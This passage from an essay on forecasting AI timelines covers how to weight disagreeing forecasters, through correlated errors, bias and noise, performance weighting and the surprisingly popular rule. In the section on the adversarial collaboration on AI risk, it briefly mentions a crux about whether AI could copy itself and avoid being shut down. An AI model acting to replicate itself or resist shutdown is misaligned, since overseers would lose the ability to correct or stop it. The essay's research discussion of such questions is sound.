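That allowance is generous. It would count Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026 as correct if powerful AI arrived as late as mid-2030. But the surveys were off by even more in the other direction. LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath scores to take about five times as long as they did, and ESPAI's respondents were off by a factor of about 17 on the Millennium problem. If forecasts are judged by the size of their errors, Todd's case for the leaders is reasonable, at least for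 tests of mathematics and programming.

Todd was not a neutral judge. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, he joined LEAP's panel that August, and he chose which questions to discuss. His selection included several that AI had overtaken early, which favors bold forecasters. But he was also quite hard on himself, finding that two of his five formal forecasts had missed, both because they were much too slow, and calling his mathematics forecast "woefully off".

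His low ranking of superforecasters fits the XPT better than recent LEAP surveys. In spring 2026, superforecasters' median forecast for time horizons was slightly higher and slightly more accurate than the experts'. Superforecasters had been slow to see how fast AI was improving, but by then they had caught up with the experts.

### From 18 months to an AGI date

So far, no long-run view has been linked to clearly better forecasts over a year or two. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk by 2100. Epoch AI's review is more relevant, since the XPT comparison didn't use AGI dates and many of its scored questions had nothing to do with AI. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about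 equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

People can agree on what benchmark scores will be and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ greatly, largely because Erdil considers benchmark scores weaker evidence of progress toward AGI than Lifland does. Benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. Many benchmark results also have a common cause. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so a forecaster who foresaw them would have looked right in all three fields because of one good judgment.

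The misses should still move some AGI dates, depending on what work a forecaster expected to fill the remaining years. Suppose that in 2026 Amira and Boris both expected AGI in 2050. Amira thought that eight of the 24 years would go to solving problems with checkable answers, and the other 16 to developing abilities such as learning on the job. Boris thought that all 24 would go to problems with checkable answers. If those problems take only a quarter of the expected time, Amira's date moves to 2044 and Boris's to 2032.

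Questions about the abilities in Amira's other 16 years would test long timelines better than another mathematics benchmark would. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for each type of forecaster. Those tournaments would help most if they included questions about practical work, such as whether an agent can run a small office for three months, because forecasters who expect AGI early should answer them differently from those who expect it late.

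## How to weight forecasters who disagree

Until questions about practical work have answers, anyone who wants a single forecast must decide how much weight to give each group. Giving every person one vote would let machine-learning researchers decide the result almost alone, because 2,778 of them answered ESPAI in 2023, while only 66 economists have taken part in LEAP. But a thousand more researchers who have read the same papers and used the same models add far fewer than a thousand separate opinions.

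Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of sources whose errors are related is only as informative as some smaller number of independent ones. The limit on that number can be very low.

### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

Suppose n people forecast the same date. Each is typically wrong by σ years, in either direction, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. An r of 0 means that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and an r of 1 means that everyone makes the same error.

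The error of the average forecast is the sum of everyone's errors divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also produces n(n − 1) terms in which two different people's errors multiply each other, each worth rσ² on average. So

average squared error = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m forecasters with independent errors, the same quantity would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

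m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of independent forecasters. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it:

| People | Worth, if r = 0 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.7 |

In a hypothetical example, 100 experts from one field are each typically wrong by 20 years, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. Their forecasts together carry about as much information as those of 1.7 independent forecasters, and their average is typically wrong by about 15 years. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be wrong by only two years.

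Now suppose the 100 people come from five fields, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.6 within each field and 0.2 across fields. Each person shares a field with 19 of the others and is in a different field from the remaining 80, so the group is equivalent to 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.2), or about 3.5 independent forecasters. Its average is typically wrong by about 11 years. Adding thousands more people from the same five fields would raise the 3.5 only to 3.6. Five people, one from each field, are equivalent to 2.8 independent forecasters, which is more than the 100 people from a single field.

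A large field should therefore not outweigh a small one just because more of its members answered. If 80 of the 100 people are computer scientists and 20 are economists, with the same correlations, averaging all 100 forecasts equally is as informative as 2.1 independent forecasters. Averaging within each field first and then averaging the two results is as informative as 2.5. This assumes that both fields are equally accurate, and a reader with good reason to think otherwise should give the more accurate field more weight.

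Nobody can measure r for AGI dates, because that would require knowing the true date. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal r either. In the one-field example, a survey would show that the experts' answers typically fall about 13 years from their own average, but not that the average itself is wrong by about 15 years.

In the invented example, consulting five fields helps because their averages differ a good deal, so some of their errors cancel. But LEAP found small differences between fields. If the fields' averages hardly differ, the correlation across fields must be almost as high as the correlation within them, and consulting five fields is little better than consulting one. The fields may all have judged the evidence well, or they may all share a mistake.

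Averaging forecasts across fields doesn't remove an error that every field shares. If every field puts AGI ten years too late, the average will also be ten years too late, no matter how many forecasters it includes. The forecasts that already have outcomes show signs of shared error, since LEAP's computer scientists, economists and superforecasters all underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

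Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and they argue that this agreement across independent methods strengthens the signal. It probably strengthens it less than it seems to, because the people behind all three methods were reacting to the same few AI models. Their suggestion to recruit cognitive scientists, econometricians and historians of technology looks like a better remedy, since a small group with different blind spots can improve an average more than a large group that shares the existing forecasters' blind spots.

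### Bias, information and noise

The correlation formula treats all error alike. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three reasons why forecasts miss. In its example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 25%.

- **Information:** A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss gives 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts still average 25%, but they now rise and fall with the outcome.
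- **Bias:** A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time gives 36%. He is too high on average, however many games he plays.
- **Noise:** A forecaster learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. She also switches between 0% and 50%, but the changes have no connection with the outcome.

In AI forecasting, consistently expecting progress too late would be bias. Noise would include changes in a person's forecast date from one week to the next or with the wording of the question. Information would include unpublished results from a model still in training.

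Satopää's team fitted this model to forecasts from IARPA's tournaments on world events, made 30 days before the outcomes were known. They measured error as the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Removing all the noise would have cut the error by about half. Removing the bias would have cut it by roughly another quarter, and the rest came from missing information.

Lower noise also explains much of the superforecasters' success. About half of their advantage over untrained people working alone came from less noise, a third from less bias and only a sixth from more information, so discipline mattered more than noticing clues that others had missed.

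Field expertise could most plausibly help by giving forecasters better information. A researcher at an AI company knows which training methods are working, and an economist knows how long firms took to reorganize around earlier technologies. Expertise could also reduce bias if a field has learned from its past misses, or increase bias if people overrate the technology they work on. There is less reason to expect expertise to reduce noise. In the tournaments, training in probability, working in teams and selecting the best performers all reduced noise, and none of these requires a degree in the subject.

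Noise is also the easiest problem to fix in a group forecast. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. When untrained people's probabilities were averaged, lower noise reduced the error score by about 0.07, while extra bias and lost information raised it by 0.02. Larger crowds didn't remove the bias. The superforecasters' advantage should therefore be smaller when their group median is compared with another group's than when individuals are compared, because averaging removes much of everyone's noise.

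A simple average underweights a forecaster who knows something important that the others don't. If 19 forecasters give a 10% chance and the twentieth, who has seen the unreleased model, gives 90%, the average is 14%. Her forecast gets the same weight as each of the others, as if it differed from them only by chance.

The tournament percentages may not apply to forecasts of a date decades away, where bias could easily matter more than noise. Satopää and his co-authors also say that separating noise from bias is difficult, and arguably impossible, when there is only one event to forecast. The arrival of AGI is one event, so nobody can yet calculate how much of each the existing forecasts contain.

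### Equal weights or weights by past accuracy

Equal weighting is the usual default because it requires no judgment about who forecasts better. Decent evidence supports it, including the XPT, where the median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones. However, when forecasters share an error, equal weighting counts it once for each of them, and it dilutes knowledge that only a few of them have.

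The best-tested alternative is a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for problems such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. An analyst asks experts several calibration questions in their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. One score measures whether the answers fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as they should, and another rewards narrow ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and ignores experts whose ranges are too unreliable.

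For example, Ines scores 0.5 for reliability and 1.2 for narrowness, so her product is 0.6. Karl's ranges are narrower and score 2, but they miss so often that his reliability is 0.05, so his product is 0.1. Ines gets 86% of the weight and Karl gets 14%.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested performance weights on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen less than once in five million if the two were equally good. They also randomly reassigned the answers among the members of each panel. Skill varied far more within the real panels than within the scrambled ones, so the differences between experts were not just luck.

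Earlier tests were less favorable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that Clemen found performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another pair of researchers found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which removed one question at a time, were biased against the method. They may be right, but Cooke was testing a method he invented, so the earlier results shouldn't be ignored.

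Much of the benefit came without weighting experts by performance. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole probability distributions with equal weights and taking the median. For AI timelines, this favors collecting several probabilities from each person and combining the curves, as ESPAI's analysts do, even if nobody agrees on the weights.

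Performance weighting is hard to use for AGI because there are no resolved AGI questions. In the tournament analysis, Satopää's team assigned forecasters with no record the same accuracy score as someone who always answers 50%. If nobody has a record, everyone gets the same score and the method reduces to equal weighting.

Analysts could use benchmark forecasts as calibration questions instead, but people who expect human-level AI by 2030 and people who expect it later have predicted benchmarks about equally well, so the weights would barely favor either view. Benchmark results are also correlated, so the effective-number formula applies to questions as well as to people. If a forecaster's errors on ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6, because one new training method raised all ten scores, her record counts as fewer than two independent tests.

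### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that doesn't require a track record. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule picks whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

Most of the Americans surveyed wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who knew it was Harrisburg answered "no" and expected to be outvoted. "No" therefore got more votes than the group had predicted, so the rule correctly picked it. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have worked, because both sides were about equally sure.

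Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art prices show why the rule might help when errors are correlated. Everyone knows that most paintings are cheap, so people who don't recognize a painting sensibly guess low, and a majority vote counts this one shared fact again for each voter. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work in the right half of the price range, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Something similar could happen if every forecaster starts from the fact that past predictions of AGI failed.

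Those questions already had answers, which is an important difference from forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on future events:

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | More popular than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% correct | 51.4% |
| Football games, students who did best on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
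| 2018 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 US elections, those who did best on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 2018 US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped slightly when the forecasters knew the subject, but it did worse than a majority vote among people who only claimed to know it. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it every time. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) reports stronger results on 500 yes-or-no problems for a related method, which combines probabilities instead of votes.

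For the rule to work on AGI forecasts, a minority would need to have better evidence and know that their evidence is rare. People who expect AGI soon often believe this about themselves, but so do skeptics who think the rest of the field is caught up in excitement. Prelec and colleagues warn that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. That answer can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

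Few surveys have collected the necessary predictions. In the survey about conscious computers, AI specialists underestimated their own group's median, which under the rule would favor the group's actual, higher figure. But the group was tiny, and its members may just have been poor judges of one another's views. A future round of LEAP could easily test the idea by asking panelists whether AGI will arrive by 2035 and what share of the panel will agree with them.

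### A separate weight for each question

Any of these rules can give a person different weights on different subjects. An AI researcher may be the best guide to what models will do in 2030 but a poor guide to how hospitals will use them. The XPT results support weighting by subject, since its experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

To use this rule, a reader divides the forecast into two parts. The reader takes the chance of a capability arriving by some date from whoever has the best record on that kind of capability, and the chance of the economic effect, if the capability arrives, from economists. Multiplying the two gives the chance that both happen.

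In this invented example, the capability is AI that can do nearly all remote work by 2035, and the effect is at least one year of 5% economic growth in the United States by 2040.

| Whose forecasts | Chance of the capability | Chance of 5% growth if it arrives | Chance of 5% growth if it doesn't | Overall chance of 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend forecasters for everything | 60% | 70% | 1% | 42% |
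| Economists for everything | 25% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| Each group for its own subject | 60% | 20% | 1% | 12% |

The 12% in the last row is 60% multiplied by 20%. Fast growth without such AI adds only 0.4 percentage points, which is the 40% chance of no such AI multiplied by a 1% chance of fast growth in that case. Averaging the two groups' overall forecasts would have given 24%, because the trend forecasters' opinions about the economy would have counted as much as the economists'.

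Direct evidence for this rule is thin. In one version of Cooke's method, an expert's weight changes from question to question, so someone who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar subject counts for less there. Colson and Cooke report that this version scored higher than fixed weights in 14 of 33 studies. But they tested it on the same questions they used to set the weights, and the method adjusts for individual confidence rather than profession.

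Multiplying also works only if both groups have the same capability in mind. An economist who gives a 20% chance of fast growth may be picturing a very good office assistant, while the trend forecasters' 60% was for something that can run a company. The economist's figure would then be too low for the system in the table. It would help to describe the system in detail and ask economists to assume it exists, as Karger's team did, but with narrower scenarios than theirs.

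The two numbers may also depend on a common cause. If the capability arrives by 2035 because AI can improve its own designs, the same ability could speed up robotics and make fast growth more likely. Economists would therefore need to know how the capability arrived.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the economic effects of AGI, so economists get more weight on that question because of their experience with earlier technologies. Someone who thinks AGI will be unlike those technologies could reasonably give them less. Capability forecasts also need to be separated by domain, since a good record of predicting mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when robots will be able to wire a house.

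### What discussion can resolve

Weights would matter less if discussion brought forecasters closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100. The 11 skeptics included nine superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

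For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated online and talked in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's moved from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, not because of anything a skeptic had argued.

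The groups could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. People in other fields have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

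Rosenberg's team also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. Participants and organizers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more if it could, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without such a finding. Learning the answer was expected to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were even weaker cruxes.

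The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, points out that we should expect weak cruxes when people disagree a lot. If one question were likely to bring their views together, their views would probably be closer already.

The gap narrowed when the question covered a longer period and a broader set of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The groups also nearly agreed on the chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. Their disagreement about AI is therefore partly about how soon its largest effects will follow and how bad they will be.

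The two groups still disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Eight weeks of discussion did little to change either group's assumptions, and a few more benchmark results might not change them either.

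Averaging forecast dates can hide disagreement. The midpoint of 2045 and 2450 is about 2248, a date neither group had any particular reason to choose. ESPAI's analysts instead average the probabilities for each year, which keeps one cluster in this century and another much later, and lets readers change the weight on each view.

These 22 people were chosen because they disagreed, and their main subject was catastrophe, so the results are only indirect evidence about timelines. But they suggest one reason why errors within a group are correlated. For both sides, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people trust their peers to respond to new evidence. Learning from peers is sensible, but when a group revises its dates together, many of the revisions may rest on the judgment of a few members.
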